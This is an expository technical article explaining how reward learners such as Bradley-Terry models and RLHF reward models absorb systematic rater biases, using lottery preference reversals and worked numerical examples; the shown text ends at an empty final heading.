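# Reward inference when systematic response bias is modelled as random noise

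## What does it mean to treat a response bias as random noise?

Reward inference means estimating how much people want things from the choices they make and the answers they give. Psychologists and economists have done it since at least the 1930s, often with lotteries. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it because it is hard to write a formula by hand that scores every possible behaviour of a robot or a chatbot. Instead, they collect human judgments, and a program called the preference learner uses them to work out a score for each option. This score, called the option's reward or value, represents how much the person wants that option.

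A reward learner cannot observe rewards directly, so it infers them from people's answers, which can be wrong in more than one way. Someone who compares the same two options on Monday and again on Thursday may choose differently for no predictable reason. This variation averages to zero over many repetitions, so statisticians call it zero-mean noise. A response bias is an error that consistently goes in the same direction. For example, a person selling a lottery ticket with a large but unlikely prize tends to ask too much for it each time. Many preference learners model the noise but not the bias, so the bias can end up in the inferred rewards.

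### From answers to rewards

A learner needs a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer for any given set of rewards. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies a single rule to many kinds of human feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options, even when the person never sees a list. Someone who compares two robot movements chooses one of them. Someone who demonstrates a movement chooses it from all the movements they could have made, and someone who switches the robot off chooses that over doing nothing. In each case, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward times a constant, β (beta). A person who follows this rule is called "Boltzmann-rational", and the rule is also common in psychology and economics.

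With only two options, A and B, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Writing r for reward:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

The same model is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to the probability of its opposite. The log-odds of choosing A over B equal β times the amount by which A's reward exceeds B's. If A has reward 2, B has reward 1 and β is 1, the log-odds are 1, and the person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

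The constant β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the better one approaches 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

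A learner does the calculation in reverse, inferring rewards from choices. If 73 of 100 comparisons favour A over B and the learner takes β to be 1, it infers that A's reward exceeds B's by about 1. With thousands of options and few comparisons of each, it searches for the rewards that make the whole set of recorded answers most probable, or updates a prior belief over possible rewards by Bayes' rule.

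Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry version the most common reward model and an approximation of human preferences that often works well.

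The Bradley-Terry model assumes noise in the rater's choices, although its formula has no separate term for it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a derivation that makes the noise explicit. On each occasion the rater perceives some difference in quality between A and B, and picks A if the difference is positive. If the perceived difference varies from one occasion to the next along a logistic curve, which resembles a normal curve with slightly heavier tails, and that curve has centre r(A) − r(B) and scale 1, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. Centring the curve on r(A) − r(B) means that any gap between the rater's perception and the true difference is treated as a random deviation with mean zero.

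For ratings and prices the corresponding model is in plain sight:

answer = true value + zero-mean noise

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulate imperfect ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 this way. They compute a rating from the true reward and add a draw from a truncated bell curve whose mean parameter is 0. Their reward model then minimises the squared gap between its scores and the ratings, so the best score for an option with many ratings is their average. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, likewise model a stated price for a lottery as the sum of money the person would find exactly as good as the lottery, plus an error with mean zero.

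### The same lotteries, chosen and priced

A researcher can ask someone to choose between two options, rate one or name a price for one. These ways of asking for a preference are called response modes. If the models above are right, each mode gives a noisy reading of the same reward, so with enough readings, every mode should rank the options in the same order.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of lotteries for which they do not. One pair looked like this:

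- **P-bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- **$-bet:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The P-bet pays $3.95 on average and the $-bet pays $3.94, so their expected values are almost equal. Many people who choose the safer P-bet from such a pair still put a higher price on the riskier $-bet. This is the classic example of a preference reversal, which means choosing one option while pricing or rating the rejected one higher.

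In the main experiment, 173 students chose from pairs of this kind. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the $-bet higher in every pair from which they had chosen the P-bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 144 students never made one. The gambles in this experiment were imaginary, but when 14 students played for real money, 11 still reversed in the classic direction at least some of the time.

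Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people who set a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the P-bet, since $4 is already close to its expected value. For the $-bet, they would need to come down about $12 from $16, and they stop well short. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point. The average prices fit this account, since students asked 7 cents less than expected value for the P-bets and $3.56 more than expected value for the $-bets. Someone who loves long shots could honestly ask more than expected value, but these same students chose the P-bet about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with their really valuing the $-bets several dollars more.

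A simpler pair of bets shows how this affects a learner. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2015) reports figures that Tversky and Thaler published in 1990 for an 8/9 chance of winning 4 against a 1/9 chance of winning 40. When asked to choose, 71% of people took the safer bet, but when asked to price the bets, 67% put the higher price on the riskier one. If we treat the group as a single noisy person and fit a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the safer bet's reward is about 0.9 above the other's when we fit the choices and about 0.7 below it when we fit the order of the prices. Each fit reproduces its own data perfectly, so a researcher who had collected only one kind of answer would see no sign of a problem. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves warned that a utility function inferred from bids or from choices deserves suspicion, since it is likely to change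 with the response mode.

### Splitting the error in two

To describe such data the model needs one more term:

answer in mode m = true value + bias of mode m for this option + zero-mean noise

The split follows ordinary practice in measurement. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines random error as the total error minus the systematic error, and its expectation is generally assumed to be zero. Bias is therefore the error that would remain after averaging endless repetitions of the same measurement. If a bet's expected value is taken as its true value, selling prices in the 1971 experiment had a bias of about −$0.07 for the average P-bet and +$3.56 for the average $-bet.

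The bias is labelled m because it changes with the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked another group of students to state the most they would pay to *buy* each bet in a different set. Those prices averaged 44 cents below expected value for the P-bets and 4 cents below for the $-bets, and this group made fewer classic reversals.

A choice is not a number, so nothing can be added to it directly, but the same terms fit inside the comparison the person makes. The log-odds of choosing A over B become

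β × [(true value of A − true value of B) + (bias for A − bias for B)]

with both biases belonging to the choice mode.

The usual learner treats the sum of the bias and the noise as noise. This assumes that the sum averages to zero for every option in every mode. The noise already does by definition, so every bias in a rating or price must be zero. For choices, the biases only need to be equal. Under this assumption, a student who asks $3.56 too much for a long shot today would have to be just as likely to ask too little for the same long shot tomorrow.

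Errors can cancel across the whole data set and still make the learned rewards wrong. If ratings are biased by +2 on half the options and −2 on the other half, the mean bias is zero, but a learner that averages each option's ratings still gets every reward wrong by 2.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the corresponding argument about the people who compare chatbot responses. Standard RLHF treats disagreement among raters as noise around one stable preference. A rater's judgments might also shift with stress or fatigue. If these shifts are independent and centred on the stable preference, they act as additional noise and average out as labels accumulate. But when working conditions consistently shift judgments in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift, even if each rater's state is independent of everyone else's. The paper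 proposes a hypothesis and an audit but reports no measurements of raters, so it isn't evidence that stress has this effect, though the point about averaging holds whatever causes the shift.

People who build preference learners know that biases exist, but they commonly leave them out of their models and hope that the noise term absorbs the effect. Metz and colleagues grant that real human feedback may contain biases, and Ghosal and colleagues simulate several.

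### More noise, a shared bias, and a bias that depends on the option

If a bathroom scale's readings vary randomly by about a kilogram, the average of twenty weighings will be close to the true weight. Suppose another scale reads two kilograms too high for tall people and correctly for everyone else. It shows 72 kg for a tall woman who weighs 70 kg, and 71 kg for her shorter brother, who weighs 71 kg. Twenty more weighings will show her as heavier every time. An owner who believes the scale's errors are random will trust the average and wrongly conclude that she is heavier.

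A scale that reads two kilograms heavy for *everybody* is a much smaller problem if you only want to know which of the two people is heavier. The table shows the same cases for the earlier example, in which A has a true value of 2 and B a true value of 1.

| Case | Bias for A | Bias for B | β | Log-odds of A | Probability of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
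| More noise | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Shared bias | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Bias for B only | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |

More noise moves the probability towards 50%. In another example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a "temperature" that is the inverse of β. Doubling it takes a simulated labeller from 90% correct on a pair to 75%, but no increase can take the labeller below 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a more general version. If a person has a stable preference and the noise is symmetric, choices and prices must both favour the same option more than half the time, though one may do so much more often than the other. Choices and prices can therefore disagree to some extent without any bias. Lopsided noise, with a mean of zero but a long tail on one side, can produce any pattern, which is one reason tests of random error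 need further assumptions.

A bias that shifts every option's value by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons between them. Lambert notes in his textbook that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. Similarly, a generous rater who gives everything an extra point still ranks the options correctly, even though the ratings are too high. This holds only if all the options go through the same response mode. If a data set has selling prices for some lotteries and buying prices for others, and sellers always ask two dollars too much, the bias affects only the lotteries with selling prices.

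A bias that depends on the option reverses the ranking whenever it favours the worse option by more than the true difference in value. In the last row of the table, the bias adds 1.5 to B, while A is truly better by only 1. A smaller bias would have kept A ahead but with the wrong margin. Adjusting β cannot make the true rewards fit these answers, because any positive β would still make A the more likely choice. A learner that treats the answers as merely noisy and keeps β at 1 can match them only by changing the rewards, and it puts B half a point above A. More data makes the learner more certain of this wrong ranking, because averaging 100 answers cuts the random error to a tenth of its size in a single answer but leaves the bias unchanged. With unlimited data, the learner converges on the best-fitting wrong reward, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter.

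## What does a reward learner converge to when the bias is missing from its model?

Most reward learners use maximum likelihood, which finds the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, the learner converges to the true rewards, up to a constant added to every reward. If the answers have a bias that the model leaves out, the learner still converges to one set of rewards, and statisticians identified that set decades ago.

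### The closest prediction the model can make

Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability q, for whatever mixture of reasons, while some candidate rewards predict a probability p. Each choice of A adds log p to the log-likelihood, and each choice of B adds log(1 − p). Over many comparisons the share of A choices settles at q, so the average contribution of one comparison approaches

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

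This is the same as −H(q) − D(q‖p), where

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

H(q) is the entropy of the person's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It doesn't contain p, so the choice of rewards can't change it. The learner can therefore raise the likelihood only by lowering D(q‖p), the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the real probability and the predicted one. This divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For example, if the person chooses A 45% of the time and the rewards predict 73%, it is about 0.175. When the data cover many pairs, the learner minimises the average divergence over all comparisons, so a pair that supplies a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the weight.

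Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) make the same argument for statistical models in general and refer readers to Halbert White for the exact conditions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) showed that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong, though this limit may not be the quantity the researcher wants. He credited Berk and Huber with raising the question earlier, independently of each other. The limit is called the pseudo-true parameter, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the actual target of the fitting procedure.

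The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, which Hjort (1990) analysed in detail in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so there is only one best-fitting parameter value, which he called the "least false" value. For rewards, this requires a chain of comparisons linking every option to every other. His equations also imply that, at the best fit, the total number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually gets. The predictions for single pairs can still be wrong, as long as the errors cancel over all of an option's opponents.

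These results carry over to the reward models behind chatbots. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the records developers have, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They do not assume that true scores exist. They prove that the usual training objective minimises the KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The effect on the rewards depends on the kind of bias.

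### A bonus attached to each option

The simplest bias gives each option a fixed bonus or penalty, regardless of which option it is compared with. Suppose raters compare three responses, X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Raters like Z's format, and this adds 1.2 to its apparent value in every comparison. With β = 1, the log-odds of choosing X over Z are 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2.

| Comparison | Choice of the first without the bonus | Choice of the first with the bonus | Prediction of the fitted model |
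| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X against Y | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| X against Z | 73% | 45% | 45% |
| Y against Z | 62% | 33% | 33% |

The fitted rewards are 1.0 for X, 0.5 for Y and 1.2 for Z, so the worst response comes first. The fit is also perfect. Writing b for the bonus, the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

[r(i) + b(i)] − [r(j) + b(j)]

which is exactly a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards are r + b. The learner can bring the KL divergence all the way down to zero by adopting those rewards, and it does. Nothing is left over in the residuals, the differences between the observed answers and the predicted ones. If the developers set aside some comparisons by the same raters as a test, the model will predict those perfectly too.

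*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this result for any number of options. Its examples of the bias are a liking for familiar formats and a liking for concise answers.

More data only narrows the learner's uncertainty around the wrong value. From 100 comparisons of X and Z alone, a 95% confidence interval for X's lead over Z would typically run from about −0.6 to 0.2, which already excludes the true lead of 1.0. With 10,000 comparisons, it would run from about −0.24 to −0.16. The KL divergence measures how fast evidence builds up against the true rewards. They predict that raters will choose X 73% of the time, but raters choose it 45% of the time, so on average each comparison multiplies the odds against the true rewards by e^0.175, or about 1.19. If the true and fitted rewards start with equal odds, the fitted ones would typically be ahead by about 40 million to one after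 100 comparisons.

Hjort showed that Bayesian estimates converge to the same limit as maximum likelihood estimates, whatever the prior, provided the prior doesn't rule that limit out. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves a similar result for a Bradley-Terry learner meant for personalising AI models. As comparisons accumulate, the learner's posterior concentrates on the closest available choice model.

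The stated uncertainty can also be wrong. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes a theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart that a misspecified Bayesian model's posterior ends up roughly bell-shaped around the maximum likelihood estimate. The posterior's width may be off, so a nominal 95% interval can contain even the best-fitting value much more or less often than 95% of the time. For X, Y and Z, the width is right because the fitted model describes the choices perfectly, but the interval is in the wrong place.

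Comparisons alone don't contain enough information for any learner to separate the bonus from the reward. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some set of biases would reproduce the observed choices exactly. For example, raters who like Z best and have no bias would give the same answers as the biased raters in the table. The learner can't distinguish the two groups by using a larger neural network, a different prior or more labels of the same kind. It needs an assumption about what biases look like, or another kind of data.

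The problem also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers rewards from the actions of a person or machine instead of asking for comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard noisy-choice model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The inferred reward is then well defined, but it may differ from the agent's actual reward.

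### A bias towards whatever comes first

Now suppose the bias is unrelated to the responses themselves. Raters favour whichever response comes first, which adds 1 to its log-odds of being chosen, and a coin toss decides the order. A's true reward exceeds B's by 1. When A comes first, its log-odds of being chosen are 2, and raters pick it 88% of the time. When B comes first, the two effects cancel, and raters pick A 50% of the time. A therefore wins 69% of comparisons overall, and a learner with no record of the order infers a reward gap of 0.80 instead of 1.

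| True gap | Inferred gap, position effect of 1 | Inferred gap, position effect of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

Each response comes first half the time, so the bias favours neither on average. Some choices now depend on the order instead of the content, so the comparisons carry less information and the percentages move towards 50%. The better response in a given pair always stays ahead, and the whole ranking is also preserved if raters compare all pairs equally often. In this respect the position effect behaves like zero-mean noise, and raters with a strong position effect look to the learner much like raters with a low β.

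The resemblance isn't exact, because small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. With a position effect of 1, a true gap of 0.5 shrinks by 21% and a true gap of 3 by 13%. If the true rewards of three responses are spaced one unit apart, the choice data imply gaps of 0.80 between neighbours and 1.67 between the best and the worst. The two smaller gaps add up to 1.60, so no set of rewards can match all three gaps and a small misfit remains.

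Shrunken reward gaps don't matter for deciding which response is better, but they do matter when the reward is weighed against something on another scale, such as the resources needed to produce a longer answer.

All of this depends on a coin toss deciding which response comes first. If A always comes first, the learner infers a gap of 2, and if A always comes second, it infers no gap. With a position effect of 1.5 and A always second, it would rank B above A by half a point. When the position effect always favors the same response, the learner counts all of it as part of that response's reward.

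A position effect is also much easier to remove than a liking for a format, if someone recorded the order. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) study language model leaderboards and add the position effect to the Bradley-Terry formula as a separate term. They estimate the log-odds for each order, average the two, and then find the rewards that best fit these averages. In the example, the log-odds of 2 and 0 average to 1, the true gap. This requires averaging the log-odds themselves. A learner that ignores order in effect averages the percentages first, which gives a gap of 0.80. The position effect cancels within each pair, so it can differ from pair to pair as long as it is equally strong in both orders.

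Sports statisticians have the same problem with home advantage. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) include a term for it when they rank teams from match results, and warn that leaving out such effects may make the conclusions invalid.

### A bias that runs in cycles

A bias can also depend on which two responses are compared, rather than on either response alone. Raters might notice a difference in tone between A and B, and a factual error when they compare B with C, but see no difference between A and C. Such biases may not amount to a consistent bonus for each response. In the extreme case, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences.

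Xing gives an exact test for whether any rewards could fit. Go round a closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, and add up the log-odds. A Bradley-Terry model can fit the choices perfectly if and only if the sum is zero for every loop. One direction is simple arithmetic, since rewards cancel around a loop:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, one can set one option's reward to 0 and find the others by adding log-odds along any path of comparisons, because every path gives the same result. The biased choices between X, Y and Z pass this test, since their log-odds of 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2 sum to zero. Passing therefore shows only that *some* reward fits the choices, and that reward may not be the true one.

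Pukdee and colleagues describe the same condition in terms of how the data was produced. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two sources, a Bradley-Terry model can always represent the preferences. They suggest that developers be wary when someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then not independent.

Xing attributes cycles to limited attention. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in reward times an attention multiplier, plus a term for habits and first impressions. The multiplier is low when the difference is hard to spot, so a 50-50 split can mean that two responses are equally good or that one is much better in a way raters overlook. The learned rewards are in the right proportions if attention is the same for all pairs, but if it varies, the log-odds around a loop of comparisons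 generally don't add up to zero.

In the paper's three-item example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters find the difference between B and C easy to see and the other differences hard, so the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but no rewards fit all three log-odds exactly, because the sum around the loop is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 and it would have to be 0. The table gives the learner's best fit for two ways of dividing up the same raters' work.

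| | What raters choose | Best fit, all pairs equally common | Best fit, A against B in 60% of comparisons and the other pairs in 20% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 47% | 55% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 76% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Fitted rewards of A, B and C | – | 0.98, 1.11, 0 | 1.14, 0.95, 0 |

When all pairs are equally common, the learner ranks B above A, although A is better and most raters prefer it when they compare the two. Out of 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, where the difference is easy to see, for a total of 128. Under the bookkeeping rule, the fitted model has to reproduce these totals, and it can only do so if B has the higher reward.

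We can split the bias into a part that rewards can express and a part that they cannot. If raters had paid equal attention to all pairs, with a multiplier of 0.4, the log-odds would have been 0.4 for A over B, 0.8 for A over C and 0.4 for B over C. Uneven attention changed these by 0, −0.4 and +1.6. Xing shows that, for small log-odds, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is nearly the same as a least-squares fit to the log-odds. With equally common pairs, the closest match to the three changes is a bonus of about 0.27 for A and 0.93 for B. The learner adds these bonuses to the rewards, just as it did with Z's format. The rest of the bias is a circular pattern, with about 0.67 too much in favour of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. This part stays in the residuals and appears in the table as an error of 13 percentage points on every pair in the column for equal frequencies.

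A purely circular bias does not change the best-fitting reward. Pukdee and colleagues built such a bias in a simulation with 16 items, whose true scores came from a small neural network. They started with choice probabilities that followed the Bradley-Terry model and altered them around loops of three items. Each item gained exactly as many wins from one opponent as it lost to another, so the best-fitting reward stayed the same. They then trained reward models on samples from both the original and the altered probabilities.

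| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the learned reward, choices follow the model | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error in the learned reward, choices with cycles | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Average error in predicted probabilities, choices follow the model | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Average error in predicted probabilities, choices with cycles | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The learned rewards approached the same target with and without cycles, but the predicted probabilities were less accurate with cycles. After a thousandfold increase in data, they were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points without cycles. Some of the 6.6 points is ordinary estimation error, which also affects the models without cycles, but more comparisons of the same kind will not remove the rest.

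The size of the residuals is a poor guide to the size of the error in the reward. The learned reward was right in this simulation despite a visible misfit, but badly wrong with X, Y and Z, where the misfit was zero.

Real votes contain some cycles too. Xing examined data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two language models' answers. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Chance produces some circularity, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The circular part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them. The best possible scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss carries one bit, and part of this small loss is sampling noise.

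The result depends somewhat on how ties are counted. Counting them as half a win for each side weakened the evidence to a p-value of 0.06. Limited attention is only one possible cause. The votes come from many people and prompts, and pooling groups with different tastes can create cycles even if every voter is consistent. The analysis still makes it unlikely that one score per model explains all the votes. However, it can't detect biases that act as a bonus, such as a liking for long answers, so it puts no limit on how large they could be.

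Xing reanalysed a visual task that gives direct evidence of uneven sensitivity. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a question with a known right answer. How steeply people's choices depended on the real difference, which corresponds to β, varied sixfold from person to person. If people like these each judged different pairs, a learner that assumed a single β would face the kind of mismatch that reversed A and B. Judging angles differs from judging chatbot answers, so the sixfold range may not carry over.

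### Ratings and prices

Learners that use ratings or prices usually assume an error that follows a bell curve. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, as Stanford's lecture notes work out, so the best-fitting reward is now the one with the smallest average squared error. If every option has a reward of its own, this is the average answer:

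learned reward = true reward + average bias for that option

As with the bonus in comparisons, the learner takes over the bias in full.

Many learners don't give each option a separate reward, however. They predict the reward from features of the option, and a bias may depend on a feature that they leave out. Suppose that

answer = θx + γz + noise

where x is a feature in the learner's model, θ is its true weight in the reward, z is a feature missing from the model, and γ is the bias that each unit of z adds to the answer. (Both features are measured from their averages.) The two features may be correlated, so write z = δx + u, where δ is how much z changes on average with each unit of x, and u is the part of z that has no correlation with x. Substituting this gives

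answer = (θ + γδ)x + γu + noise

The last two terms are uncorrelated with x, so a least-squares fit on x alone converges to

learned weight = θ + γδ

Economists call this the omitted-variable formula. Suppose raters give one extra point for each unit of accuracy and half a point for every extra 100 words, but the learner's model includes only accuracy. The learned weight on accuracy then depends on how length varies with accuracy in the data, even if the raters and their bias stay the same. If each unit of accuracy comes with 60 extra words on average, the weight is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. If it comes with 60 fewer words, the weight is 0.7. If it comes with 250 fewer, the weight is −0.25, as if raters disliked accuracy.

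Adding length to the model returns the weight on accuracy to its correct value of 1. But the learner also assigns a reward of half a point to every 100 words, because the ratings don't show that the effect of length is a bias. A model with more features, or a large neural network that can learn to detect length by itself, attributes the bias to the right feature but still includes it in the reward. Someone still has to decide that length shouldn't count and subtract its effect.

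When the omitted feature is unrelated to everything in the model, it distorts the rewards learned from comparisons but not those learned from ratings. For ratings, δ is zero and the learned weight is correct. If raters give an extra point to whatever they see first, and the order is random, every option gains half a point on average and the gaps between options don't change. In comparisons, the same kind of bias shrinks the gaps, as the table for position effects showed, because the link between rewards and choice probabilities is curved.

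### Predicting the direction of the error

Whether a researcher can predict which way the rewards will move depends on both the bias and how the data are collected. When each option has its own reward and the bias acts as a bonus, the researcher only needs to know which options the bias favours, because their rewards rise relative to the others however often each pair appears. When the learner works from features, the researcher also needs to know the sign of δ, which depends on the set of options and not on the people judging them.

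When biases belong to pairs, how fully the learner absorbs them depends on whether the comparisons form loops. If raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, there is no loop. The biased reward differences then cannot contradict each other, so the learner absorbs any bias completely. A bias of 0.5 towards A in the first comparison raises A's lead over both B and C by 0.5.

Once raters also compare both A and B with C, those comparisons pull against the bias. When log-odds are small and the three pairs are equally common, two thirds of a bias between A and B ends up in the learned gap between them, and one third stays in the residuals. Relative to C, A rises and B falls by a third of the bias each. If A against B makes up 80% of the data and the other two pairs 10% each, the learned gap includes 94% of the bias. That share falls to 31% if A against B makes up only 10% and the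 rest is split evenly. The gap still moves towards the side that the bias favours, so the direction of the shift is predictable, though its size is not.

When several pairs are biased at once, the direction of the learned preference can also depend on how often each pair is compared. In Xing's example, the same rater habits lead the learner to rank B first when all pairs are equally common and A first when A against B makes up 60% of the comparisons. Hjort made the general point that if two laboratories study the same phenomenon with a wrong model but sample their cases differently, their estimates converge to different values, even if neither has made a mistake. The discrepancy will not shrink as they collect more data, unless one of them changes its sampling.

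The effect of a bias is easier to predict when raters compare every pair equally often, because the learned ranking then follows each option's total number of wins, as Song and colleagues note for tournaments. A researcher who knows how the bias changes those totals can work out how it changes the ranking.

Feedback on chatbots is often far from balanced in this sense. When raters see only two responses to each prompt, the comparisons form no loops, and a separate reward for each response could absorb any average bias without leaving a residual. A neural reward model, however, scores responses to all prompts with the same weights, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. How a bias spreads then depends on which features tend to occur together in the collected responses, much as in the omitted-variable formula.

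## Which way do inferred values move when choices and prices are pooled?

When a learner pools choices with prices, the usual bias in prices shifts its inferred values in favour of the $-bet. The size of the shift depends on the share of answers that are prices, as an example with one person and two bets shows.

### One person and two kinds of question

This example uses two bets from an experiment in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024). The P-bet is a 94% chance of $4.75 and the $-bet is a 19% chance of $23.50, so both pay about $4.47 on average. Suppose a slightly cautious person finds the P-bet exactly as good as $4.44 in cash and the $-bet as good as $3.94. These sums are the bets' certainty equivalents. If the learner measures reward in these dollars and takes β to be 1, the P-bet leads by 0.5 log-odds, which implies that the person chooses it 62% of the time.

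When the same person prices the bets, a bias adds $1.00 to the $-bet. The $-bet now leads by 0.5, so the P-bet gets the higher price only 38% of the time. The example assumes that only the prices are biased.

A learner that pools choices and prices records which bet came out ahead each time and fits one reward to each bet. If half the answers are prices, the P-bet comes out ahead 50% of the time and the learner infers that the person is indifferent. If 80% are prices, the P-bet comes out ahead 0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 38%, or about 43% of the time, and the inferred reward is about 0.30 higher for the $-bet.

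A researcher who added price questions halfway through a study would see the inferred value of the $-bet rise towards that of the P-bet and perhaps exceed it. The researcher could mistake this for a change in the person's taste, when only the mix of questions had changed. If nobody recorded which answers were prices, the researcher could not detect the problem from the residuals.

### From two bets to an attitude to risk

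Learners usually want to predict what people will think of lotteries they have not seen yet. Economists often do this by assuming that winning x dollars has a utility of x^α, where the exponent α describes the person's attitude to risk. The certainty equivalent c of a chance p of winning x then satisfies

c^α = p × x^α, so c = x × p^(1/α)

With α = 1, the person values every lottery at its average payout. They avoid risk if α is lower and seek it if α is higher. The person in the example has an α of 0.93. The table shows what the learner infers from different mixes of questions, and the fair price this implies for a new lottery, a 1% chance of $1,000.

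| Share of prices in the data | Lead of the P-bet | Inferred α | Inferred worth of a 1% chance of $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.93 | $7.10 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.96 | $8.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | $10.00 |
| 80% | −0.30 | 1.04 | $12.00 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 1.07 | $13.60 |

When prices make up 80% of the data, a financial advice program using the inferred values would tell this person to buy the new ticket for $11. The ticket's average payout is $10, and it is worth only $7.10 to someone with this person's taste. On the original pair, the learner's error was 80 cents, because it inferred a $0.30 lead for the $-bet when the P-bet actually led by $0.50. On the new ticket, the error is almost $5, because the learner attributes the high prices to a general liking for long shots, and the new ticket is a much longer shot than either bet.

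### A separate noise level for each mode

If prices seem less trustworthy than choices, the learner could have a separate β for each mode:

log-odds in mode m = β(m) × [r(P-bet) − r($-bet)]

The choices fit only if the P-bet has the higher reward, whereas the prices fit only if the $-bet does. A low β for prices makes the learner give them less weight, but no positive β can change which bet they rank higher.

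If the learner estimates both values of β from the data, it fits the mode that supplied more answers and sets β to 0 for the other, which treats those answers as random. When 80% of the answers are choices, the learner ignores the prices and happens to get the right result. When 80% are prices, it ignores the choices. If β for prices is 1, estimating both values then makes the error worse, increasing the $-bet's lead from 0.30 to 0.50.

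A developer who already suspects the prices can set β for them by hand. When 80% of the data are prices and β for choices is 1, lowering β for prices to 0.5 only reduces the $-bet's lead from 0.30 to about 0.25. At a β of 0.25, the learner infers that the person is indifferent. It recovers the P-bet's true lead only at a β of 0, when the prices no longer count. A negative β would fit the prices for this pair, but it would also imply that the person asks less for a 50% chance of $20 than for a 50% chance of $10. The learner needs a term that subtracts $1.00 from the price of the $-bet.

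### Estimates from real answers

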